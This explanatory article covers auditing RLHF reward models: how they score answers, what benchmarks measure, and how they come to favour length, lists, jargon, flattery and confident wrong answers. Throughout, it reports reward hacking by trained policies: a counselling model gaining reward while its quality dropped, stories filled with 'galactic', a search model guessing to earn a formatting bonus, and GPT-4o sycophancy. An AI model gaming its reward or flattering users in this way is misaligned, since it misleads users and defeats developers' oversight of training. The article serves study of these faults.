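# Auditing Reward Models: Finding What They Reward and Whether It Predicts the Trained Model's Faults

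## What is a reward model, and why is it hard to see what it rewards?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a language model's answer and returns a single number, called a score. Developers train it on human comparisons of answers, then use its scores to train the language model, which is called the policy in this role. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because many qualities of a good answer are hard to check with code. For example, nobody can write code that checks whether a condolence letter is tactful, but most people can read two drafts and pick the more tactful one.

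Training makes higher-scoring answers more common, so a reward model that gives extra credit for flattery will push the policy toward flattery, whatever its developers intended. An audit of a reward model is a systematic attempt to find out what it rewards, beyond how often it agrees with human labels on average.

### From comparisons to a score

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the order of training for ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that can already continue text, trains it to imitate good answers written by people or other models, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this last phase, the model being trained, called the policy, answers a prompt. Reward signals, which can be any source of a score, rate the answers, and an update makes high-rated answers more likely and low-rated ones less likely. A reward model is a reward signal that developers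 build from comparisons between answers.

Annotators make the comparisons by reading a prompt with two answers and marking the one they prefer. The prompt, its two answers and the label form a preference pair. Some projects ask for rankings instead, which yield many pairs at once. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, annotators ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. These labels are less authoritative than an answer key in mathematics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people judge under instructions and time pressure, that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

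The reward model itself usually begins as a language model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes the default design: developers attach a small linear layer that turns the network's final hidden state (the list of numbers that represents the text at its last word or word fragment) into one score. They fit that score to the labels with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

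P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ converts any number into a probability. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the gap is 1.0 and the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the preference pairs. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so wrong predictions produce a larger loss and change the network's weights more.

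This procedure doesn't set a zero point for the scores. Scores of 102.0 and 101.0 predict the same 73% as any other pair one point apart. More generally, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 5 for a poem and a score of 3 for tax advice therefore can't be compared, because the two responses are for different prompts.

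A reward model's raw scores can mislead when compared across datasets. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model, used one reward model to score three public collections of preference pairs. The rejected answers in Arena Human Preference averaged 12.08, while the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, a collection of much shorter answers, averaged −4.23. This doesn't mean the rejected Arena answers are better, because scores are only meaningful when compared within a collection. In each collection, the chosen answers scored about 4 to 7 points above the rejected ones. Yet the recipe relies on the zero point elsewhere, penalizing over-long answers only when their raw score is positive.

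The formula also assumes that each answer has one underlying strength, which the labels measure with some noise. The usual justification for this assumption is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. If someone's preferences obey a few axioms, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), then a single utility function can represent them. According to *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with Lambert's book, essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF. Preferences drift during labelling, shift with framing, are sometimes circular, and cover several qualities that the score combines into one number. A gap of 1.0 can therefore mean that every annotator mildly prefers A, or that 73% of them firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B.

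### How the score shapes the policy

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which involves no further training. A developer draws N answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Even this can magnify a quirk. If 5% of a policy's answers open with a compliment and the reward model always scores those highest, then with N = 16, about 56% of the selected answers will open with a compliment (1 − 0.95^16).

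Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version. The policy produces 16 answers to a prompt, and each answer's *advantage* is its score minus the average score of the 16. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Subtracting the average also removes any constant added to every score for the same prompt, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect the update. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 32 prompts per step.

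Repeated often enough, such updates can carry the policy far from its starting point, toward answers unlike any that the annotators compared. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty, a term that keeps the policy's answer probabilities close to those of its starting model. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first set of probabilities has moved from the second, and β sets the price of moving. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) includes this objective in its primer on RLHF. The Rufus-Air developers kept a small penalty (β = 0.001) while training their model to search the web, a stage in which another language model did the scoring. Without the penalty the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its word choices are, drifted from 0.72 to 1.12; with it, entropy rose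 to 0.94. A KL penalty limits how far the policy travels. It does nothing to correct the direction in which the reward points.

When the direction is wrong, the result is reward hacking, in which the policy earns more reward while the quality that developers wanted the reward to measure stays the same or gets worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, applies the term to every kind of reward signal, but some of the clearest cases involve reward models. Baldo and colleagues trained a policy to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model built from the judgements of clinical psychologists. The reward rose throughout training, but the policy's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the last step. A language model graded the benchmark, and scores from two other judge models also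 declined.

Meanwhile, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%. In a second experiment, almost every short story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. One "Okay" is harmless, so an annotator who saw it in a single pair would have had no reason to mark it down, and the fault is visible only across hundreds of replies.

### Why the preferences stay hidden

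A reward model's score doesn't show why an answer received it. If one answer scores one point higher than another, the cause might be a correct fact, a warmer tone, a bulleted list or some mixture of these.

Reading the training data doesn't settle what a reward model rewards either. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, describes reward models trained on millions of human judgements, in datasets so large, noisy and mixed that labelling artefacts and unintended biases get in. Repairing the data is also hard. After finding which behaviours their policy had exploited, Baldo and colleagues wrote about 15,000 new preference pairs to counter them, added these to the roughly 30,000 original pairs, and trained the counselling reward model again. Its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it ranks the answers as the labels do, rose only from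 78.48% to 78.61%. The policy hacked the new reward model as well, mostly through different behaviours. This is one reward model in one field, but it suggests that known faults can be a poor guide to the faults that remain.

Developers also seldom release the reward models behind their products. The counselling model is proprietary, and the conversations used with it are private patient data. Outside researchers work mainly with published reward models, such as the Skywork model that Rufus-Air relies on. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) found that developers used grading criteria to train Kimi K2, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4 and other large models, but often documented these practices only in part.

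Finally, a reward model is rarely used alone. OpenAI combines signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the finished model. A reward model's influence can therefore shrink even when the reward model itself doesn't change. OpenAI believes something like this happened in 2025, when new signals in a GPT-4o update weakened the influence of the one that had been limiting flattery. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI again attributes a strange habit of its models to one of many small incentives.

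### Programs, judges and the place of reward models in 2026

For mathematics and code, developers can often do without a reward model, because a program can check the result. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose developers scored programming answers by running test cases from LeetCode, a bank of coding exercises. They returned to preference-based training in the final stages to improve the model's language. Checking by program also has weaknesses. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes that many correct answers can be written in more than one way, and that a proof is hard to check at all. A policy can also hack a simple rule. The Rufus-Air developers gave a bonus reward for putting the final answer in a box, but withdrew it after their search model learned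 to get it by guessing without searching.

An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt to compare or grade answers, often against written criteria known as a rubric. An auditor can at least read these criteria. But Baldo and colleagues stress that a rubric covers only what its writers thought to include, whereas a reward model can pick up qualities that people recognise but cannot easily list. This is a fair argument for reward models, though they pick up unwanted preferences in the same way.

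Many developers combine these methods. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model, describes rules as precise but narrow. It describes "outcome reward models" as giving steady scores and making training efficient, but as easier to hack. "Generative reward models", which are language models that produce an evaluation, are harder to hack but give more variable scores. The report presents these design judgements without measurements and does not explain how the outcome models were trained. The names also don't reliably show how a reward model was made. The generative reward model in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) looks like an LLM judge because it compares each answer with a fixed reference, but its developers trained it on preference pairs with a loss much like the one above. For an audit, the name matters less than whether the standard was written down or learned from comparisons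 and stored in the model's weights.

Learned reward models are still used for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as conversation, advice and creative writing. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a policy trained on chat prompts with a reward model scored 77.0 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, after an adjustment for length and formatting. A policy trained on mathematics with checkable answers scored 62.8. The two runs differed in their prompts as well as their rewards, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the reward model.

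Rufus-Air uses the reward model in the last stage of training because a reward that a policy can game does less damage in a short time. That stage raised the trained model's win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard from 38.56% to 52.97%. Its developers excluded instruction-following and tool-use prompts from the stage because they had found that the reward model could not reliably tell whether an answer met complex constraints.

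### What an auditor can get at

An auditor with access only to scores can submit a prompt and an answer and get back a number. The auditor can then run controlled experiments by changing one feature of an answer, keeping the rest the same, and checking whether the score changes. Scores are also enough to run an automated method like ARGO, from Sodhi and colleagues, which searches for written criteria that reproduce a reward model's choices. However, the scores provide information only about the answers that the auditor or the search submitted.

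To examine a reward model's internals, an auditor needs the network's weights. Because the last layer is linear, the score is exactly w·h + b, where h is the final hidden state, w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. The auditor can therefore compute how much any change in h adds to the score, and trace that change back through earlier layers. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) analyses how helpfulness and harmlessness appear inside the network. Most of the work in studying internals is figuring out what the numbers in h represent, because they aren't labelled.

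Most people outside the companies can test only the policy, not the reward model. A chatbot's answers reflect its original training text, the examples it learned to imitate, and every reward signal, weighted as the developer chose. If the chatbot flatters users, the reward model may reward flattery too highly. Equally, the reward model may have been sound but outweighed by another signal, or the chatbot may have flattered users before reinforcement learning began.

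## What do reward model benchmarks measure?

A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with answers whose quality is already known. A tester scores every answer with the reward model and usually reports accuracy, the share of prompts for which the best answer gets the highest score. The test takes little compute because it doesn't require training a policy.

### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

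The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released *RewardBench*, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, in 2024. Each prompt has one chosen and one rejected answer, and a reward model is correct if it scores the chosen one higher, so guessing would earn 50%. The prompts cover chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The accompanying paper, *RewardBench* (2024), acknowledges that the developers had little human preference data. They produced most pairs semi-automatically and then checked them by hand.

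RewardBench soon became too easy for reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists eight earlier open reward models, seven of which score above 90%. It also compares 31 models on RewardBench and newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, scores on the newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same.

Ai2 responded with *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder test with new material. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from unreleased questions that people had typed to a chatbot and agreed to share. The safety prompts come from an existing dataset, and the developers wrote the Ties prompts. The last column below gives the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in their ranking.

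| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right | Top model's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree that it is accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a constraint that code can check, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | It matches a majority vote of model answers, confirmed by hand | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It handles a harmful request as written rubrics require | 96.7 |
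| Focus | 495 | It addresses the question asked, while the wrong answers address an altered one | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | 81.2 |

Outside Ties, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. This format is also harder than a single pair, because the reward model must score the right answer above all three wrong ones. If it does so for any given wrong answer 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it succeeds on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of prompts. The figure would be 90% if the errors always fell on the same prompts, and 70% if no two errors fell on the same prompt.

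Real errors seem to overlap somewhat. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested their own reward model on RMB, a benchmark that also uses lists of answers. On its helpfulness questions, the model picked the best of two answers 80.0% of the time and the best of three 68.2% of the time. If its errors had been independent, the second figure would have been 64%.

Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, partly because a model must usually rank the correct answer above three wrong ones instead of one. An earlier Skywork model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, fell from 93.1% to 71.8%. If its errors were independent, the extra wrong answers alone would lower its score by 12 points, to 81% (0.931 cubed). Harder material would account for the other 9 points. This split is rough, partly because the Ties domain has its own scoring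 rule.

A Ties prompt might ask for a colour of the rainbow. The reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should also be larger than the spread among the correct ones. If "red" scores 6.0, "green" 5.5 and "brown" 2.0, the model passes both checks. If they score 9.0, 3.0 and 2.0 instead, it passes only the first. Training on those scores would push a policy much harder toward always answering "red" than away from answering "brown".

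The overall score is a plain average of the six domains, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. Scores on the small domains are also noisy. Instruction following has only 160 prompts, so a score of 66.3% has a margin of error of about 7 points.

### What other benchmarks add

RewardBench 2 mostly avoids matters of taste. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) included them in a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). PPE has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The tester checks how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the voter chose, leaving out ties.

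No reward model should be expected to match 100% of such votes, because people often disagree with each other. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of only about 63% among annotators of one Anthropic dataset. They also found opposing judgements on 45.6% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B agrees with 70.6% of PPE's voters, which may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

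PPE's second part uses 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. For each prompt, Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers from a single language model and marked them with the test's checking program, so the wrong answers are mistakes the model made without being told to. A tester can then have the reward model choose among K answers and plot how often its choice is correct as K rises from 1 to 32. On the coding test, many of these curves eventually fell, because a larger selection gave the reward models more chances to find a wrong answer they overrated.

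RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts but varies the style and length of the answers, so a tester can see whether a reward model still scores a correct answer in plain prose above a wrong one with more detail and formatting. JudgeBench concentrates on hard problems in mathematics, coding and reasoning, where correctness should determine which answer scores higher. Other benchmarks are narrower. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) covers legal answers and lists others for images, retrieved documents and agents.

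### Which reward models lead in late 2026?

Among reward models that output a score directly, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B still leads the published comparisons more than a year after its release in July 2025. In the table below, Skywork's scores come from *Skill-RM* (2026) and the other scores come from Liu, Wang and their colleagues. Starling-RM-34B was among the top five models when RewardBench launched.

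| Model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 45.5 | 67.1 | 63.8 |

The lead is less clear once generative reward models are included. RationaleRM-Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 82.0 on JudgeBench. Instruction following is also hard for generative models. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) tests a new judge that uses tools and written criteria, which scored 55.0 on the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2. The next best model in that comparison scored 41.9, and both scores are below the Skywork model's 66.3.

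The RewardBench 2 ranking is out of date for general-purpose LLM judges, where its highest-scoring entries are Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 77.7. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) provide some evidence on newer judges. They used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to pick the best 30% of 1,512 answers, which human annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Claude's selection averaged 3.23, while the selections of six open reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged between 3.20 and 3.33. On this task, at least, a recent commercial model had no advantage over much smaller specialised ones.

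A difference of a few points on a benchmark means little, because two papers can report scores further apart than that for the same model. Liu and colleagues report a JudgeBench score of 59.7 for the reward model ArmoRM, while Wang and colleagues report 53.2.

### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks pairs correctly, but not which kinds of answers it wrongly prefers. Two reward models could each rank 90% of pairs correctly, even if one errs at random and the other errs whenever the wrong answer flatters the user. Only the second would reliably reward flattery.

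A reward model's preferences can nearly reverse while its accuracy changes by only about six points. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested the leading Skywork model on 291 pairs in which one answer drew on stored facts about the user. Annotators preferred the personalised answer in 45.0% of pairs, but the model chose it in 81.1%. Its accuracy was 52.9%, lower than the 55.0% it would have scored by always choosing the other answer. Without the stored facts in its input, the model chose the personalised answer in only 19.6% of pairs, and its accuracy was 58.8%.

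An average score can also hide a bias that a breakdown would show. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces RM-Bench results by difficulty. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 averages 67.6%, but it scores 88.9% on the easy comparisons and 42.1% on the hard ones. The hard score is below the 50% expected by chance, so something in those pairs must be biasing the model toward the wrong answer.

Such a bias may come from the language model that a reward model was built on. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank answers from their own base model, or from closely related models, slightly higher than other reward models do. A benchmark whose answers all came from one model family would favour reward models from that family. RewardBench 2 uses answers from 20 models partly for this reason.

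Accuracy also ignores the size of score gaps. A win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 10, although the two produce very different advantages in reinforcement learning. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) used the leading Skywork model to score five answers to each of 3,854 prompts, with the answers drawn from generators chosen to differ in quality. The median gap between the best and worst answer was 17.93. Taken literally, the Bradley–Terry formula converts that gap to odds of about 60 million to one that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer, which no set of human votes could justify. Yet 11.5% of the prompts had at least two answers with exactly equal scores, because the model was run in a low-precision number format.

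Benchmarks also omit how a reward model's scores compare across prompts. Developers sometimes use a reward model to filter a whole dataset, keeping the highest-scoring answers whatever prompt they belong to. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models to test whether accuracy predicts how well they do this. At 1.7 billion parameters, the most accurate version ranked 76.1% of pairs correctly, but the answers it selected were rated 0.118 points lower on average than those selected by a version with 75.3% accuracy. The less accurate version had also learned how good the answers to each prompt were on average.

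They then subtracted a separate constant from each prompt's scores in the six open reward models. This leaves accuracy unchanged, but the selected answers became worse for all six, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. So in these models, the overall level of a prompt's scores carries some information about quality.

Finally, a benchmark shows only how a reward model scores the answers in that benchmark. The answers in RewardBench 2 come largely from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which were not trained to score well on the reward model under test. During training, a policy can drift toward answers unlike these, as the counselling policy did when it began most replies with "Okay".

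Even within a benchmark, difficulty depends on how developers produce the wrong answers. For the Factuality domain, Malik and colleagues collected some natural errors and instructed models to insert others. Reward models detected the natural errors less reliably, but more than half of the material uses inserted ones. The domain's scores may therefore overstate how well reward models catch the mistakes a policy makes on its own.

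### Saturation and contamination

It is well established that the first RewardBench is saturated, with the best models scoring about 95%. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) adds that RewardBench's design favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. RM-Bench may be the next to saturate, since one variant of the leading Skywork model averages 96.0% on it. On RewardBench 2, the top scores leave almost no room for improvement in Focus and Safety but plenty in instruction following.

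Contamination means that training data contains test material. Lambert describes the usual check, a search for runs of words or characters that appear in both. It misses close copies, such as a mathematics problem with new numbers.

Researchers have found overlap between RewardBench and reward models' training data, but they haven't shown that it inflated scores. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that the RewardBench team warned its developers that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the test. The developers removed the suspect pairs, cutting the dataset from 80,000 to 77,000, and retrained their models with the same settings, and scores went up. The removed pairs may have been poor training data, or enough overlap may have remained to help. The developers still found 460 RewardBench prompts that shared a run of more than seven words or word fragments with the cleaned dataset.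 They also found many matches in another popular preference dataset.

Developers can also tune to a benchmark without training on its prompts. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models and found that these models' scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed more closely than the scores of other developers' models did. They suggest that the other developers had optimised for the first version.

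The new prompts in RewardBench 2 reduce both problems, but they are published, so anyone assembling training data can use them. Frick and colleagues' remedy for PPE is to collect a new set of human votes from Chatbot Arena whenever the old one may have leaked.

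## Do reward models favour long, polished or confident answers?

An auditor who suspects that a reward model favours an attribute such as length or confidence has to test that attribute directly. The choice of method matters because the same reward model can appear to favour long answers in one test and penalise them in another.

### How to test for a suspected bias

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, scored the answers in RewardBench 2 with five reward models. Longer answers tended to score higher under all five, with rank correlations between length and score from 0.27 to 0.61 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But when the researchers lengthened correct answers to maths problems, four of the five models became less likely to choose them over wrong ones.

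These results don't conflict. Long answers in a dataset may contain more facts than short ones, or come from better language models, so even a reward model that ignores length could give them higher scores. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with tone. If the negative answers in a dataset also contain more typos, comparing the average rewards of negative and positive answers also measures the effect of typos, and could show a large effect of tone for a reward model that ignores tone.

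A better test uses counterfactual pairs: two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single attribute. The attribute's bias strength is then

average of [ r(answer with the attribute) − r(same answer without it) ]

over many prompts. Reber and colleagues call this the average treatment effect, a term from statistics. It can depend on the starting point. Making helpful answers unhelpful may change the reward by a different amount than making unhelpful answers helpful, so an auditor should report which of the two the test did.

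Few datasets contain such pairs, so auditors usually have a language model write them. Reber and colleagues paid only about $60 to have 25,000 film reviews rewritten twice. But a language model rarely changes only what it was told to change. It also corrects typos and tidies the formatting, and a reward model may respond to those changes instead.

Reber and colleagues address this by rewriting each answer twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back, and comparing the two rewrites. They tested the method on an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, after adding typos to the reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When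 GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the typos were still gone and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as the researchers added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

The side effects cancel if the rewriting model introduces the same ones in both directions and their effect on the reward doesn't depend on the attribute. Length is hard to isolate because lengthening an answer always adds something, such as examples, facts or repetition, and what a language model adds when lengthening may differ from what it cuts when shortening. A test of length therefore measures the effect of whatever the model changes when told to lengthen an answer.

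Even so, when Reber and colleagues applied the correction to several leading reward models of the time, the estimated effects of length were much smaller than in the raw comparison. They conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of the raw comparison.

### Five attributes, checked against human votes

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to test five attributes that are common in language models' writing:

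- length, meaning more words without more substance
- structure, meaning lists instead of prose
- jargon, meaning technical terms that the question doesn't need
- sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user and praise for the question
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims and few specific ones

They used 100 questions per attribute, taking those for length, structure and jargon from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, where a reader needs details. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to amplify the attribute, and then rewrote that version to remove it. Three people judged each pair of rewrites, and their majority vote became the human verdict.

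The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork preference data. On average, they chose the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, the vague one in about 61% and the verbose one in 60.1%. People chose the structured answer about as often as the reward models did, but chose the verbose answer only 33.7% of the time. The gap on verbose answers therefore comes at least as much from people disliking them as from reward models favouring them.

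The jargon results show why the human votes are necessary. The reward models chose the jargon-heavy answer in 47.5% of pairs, which looks almost neutral, but people chose it in only 20.9%. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the jargon pairs. Two sets of choices made independently at those rates would differ on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models' choices had essentially no connection with people's.

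The researchers also measured how strongly each attribute correlated with an answer being chosen. The average correlation was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so answers with more of these attributes tended to do better with the reward models and slightly worse with people. The averages include structure, which people also liked.

The human judgments are fairly noisy. After the researchers dropped ties and split votes, about 90 pairs per attribute remained, so a figure of 60% has a margin of error of up to 10 points. Their agreement statistics imply that all three annotators made the same choice on only about 16% of the length pairs. Agreement was much higher on vagueness, but the researchers judged those pairs themselves. Their appendix also prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, since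 people clearly saw a difference between the two versions.

### Tracing the preferences to training data

To find out where the preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. A reward model can lower its training loss by learning these patterns, whether or not the list or the technical term was the reason for the choice.

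Part of the gap between the 65.5% preference in the data and the 89.5% preference in the reward models comes from how the test counts. Suppose two answers differ only in structure and people choose the structured one 65.5% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula fits this exactly by giving structure a bonus of 0.64 points, since σ(0.64) = 0.655. A reward model with that bonus would score the structured answer higher in every such pair, so the test would report a preference of 100%. Bias strength is needed to measure the size of a bonus, because a count of wins only shows how consistent it is. Training can exploit even a small bonus if it is consistent.

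An imbalance in the data doesn't prove that the data caused the bias, so the researchers changed the data to get stronger evidence. They amplified an attribute in answers that annotators had already rejected, creating 500 to 1,000 new pairs per attribute, and trained the reward models further on these pairs. The rate at which the models chose the amplified answer fell by about 30 points for vagueness, 26 for jargon and 15 for length, while scores on the original RewardBench barely changed. Labels can clearly weaken these preferences. It is plausible that the original labels created them, but this experiment can't rule out a contribution from the underlying language models.

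### Newer reward models can penalise length

Length is the best documented of these biases. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2024) also studied it in trained policies. Developers have tried to remove the bias, and tests by Fein and colleagues suggest that some overcorrected.

They built their test from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is the original or the expanded version.

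The table below gives the results, along with those of two other tests from the same study. "DeBERTa" is an older reward model from the OpenAssistant project, and the Ai2 model is one that Malik and colleagues released with RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Chooses concise correct answer (%) | Chooses verbose correct answer (%) | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Agrees with a user's wrong answer (%) |
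|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 |
| Ai2 Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 |

DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were of similar length, but it chose the correct one 83.7% of the time when that solution was much longer. The four newer models were less accurate on the verbose solutions. The Ai2 model's accuracy fell by 25 points, to not far above chance, and the leading Skywork model's fell by 7.5.

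Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. They didn't test this by retraining a model without the curation. They also rewrote the correct solutions only once, so the newer models' scores may partly reflect other changes from the rewriting, such as repetitive phrasing.

Developers can easily overcorrect for length, because length is partly a sign of quality. A longer answer may include a step or a warning that the reader needs. A developer who removes all the extra reward for length also removes some that the answer deserved.

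The usual check on a length correction pools all prompts, which can hide overcorrection. Huang and colleagues published a method that estimates how reward changes with length across a whole dataset and subtracts the trend. Fein and colleagues applied it to their five reward models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. With all prompts pooled, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N and reinforcement learning compare answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation for the smallest Skywork model went from +0.09 to −0.23, so a mild preference for long answers became a stronger preference for short ones.

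On GSM8K, the same method erred in the other direction. The Ai2 model's within-prompt correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.15, and its accuracy when selecting one of 64 solutions to each problem fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

A correction can also shorten answers but make other faults worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama policy with the leading Skywork model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or word fragments) in an answer. Under the heaviest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. A length penalty also discourages expressions of doubt because they make answers longer.

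Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough evidence to show that its method had removed a bias instead of shifting the problem to another attribute. The researchers also proved that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show this on their own, however many attributes the test covers. Showing it requires optimising against the corrected reward model and examining the resulting answers.

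### Hedged answers lose reward

Reward models favour confident answers even without length penalties. Fein and colleagues took questions from four datasets and compared plain answers with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A reward model that can do the task should rank plain correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers and plain wrong answers.

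Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, the leading Skywork model scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one in only 46.3% of comparisons. On the maths questions, it did so in 26.5%. A policy trained on those scores could often get a higher reward for an unhedged wrong answer than for a hedged correct one.

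Admitting doubt about a wrong answer rarely raised its score either. On MMLU, the leading Skywork model scored the hedged wrong answer above the plain wrong one only 2.4% of the time. The exceptions included the Ai2 model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher in 62.6% of cases.

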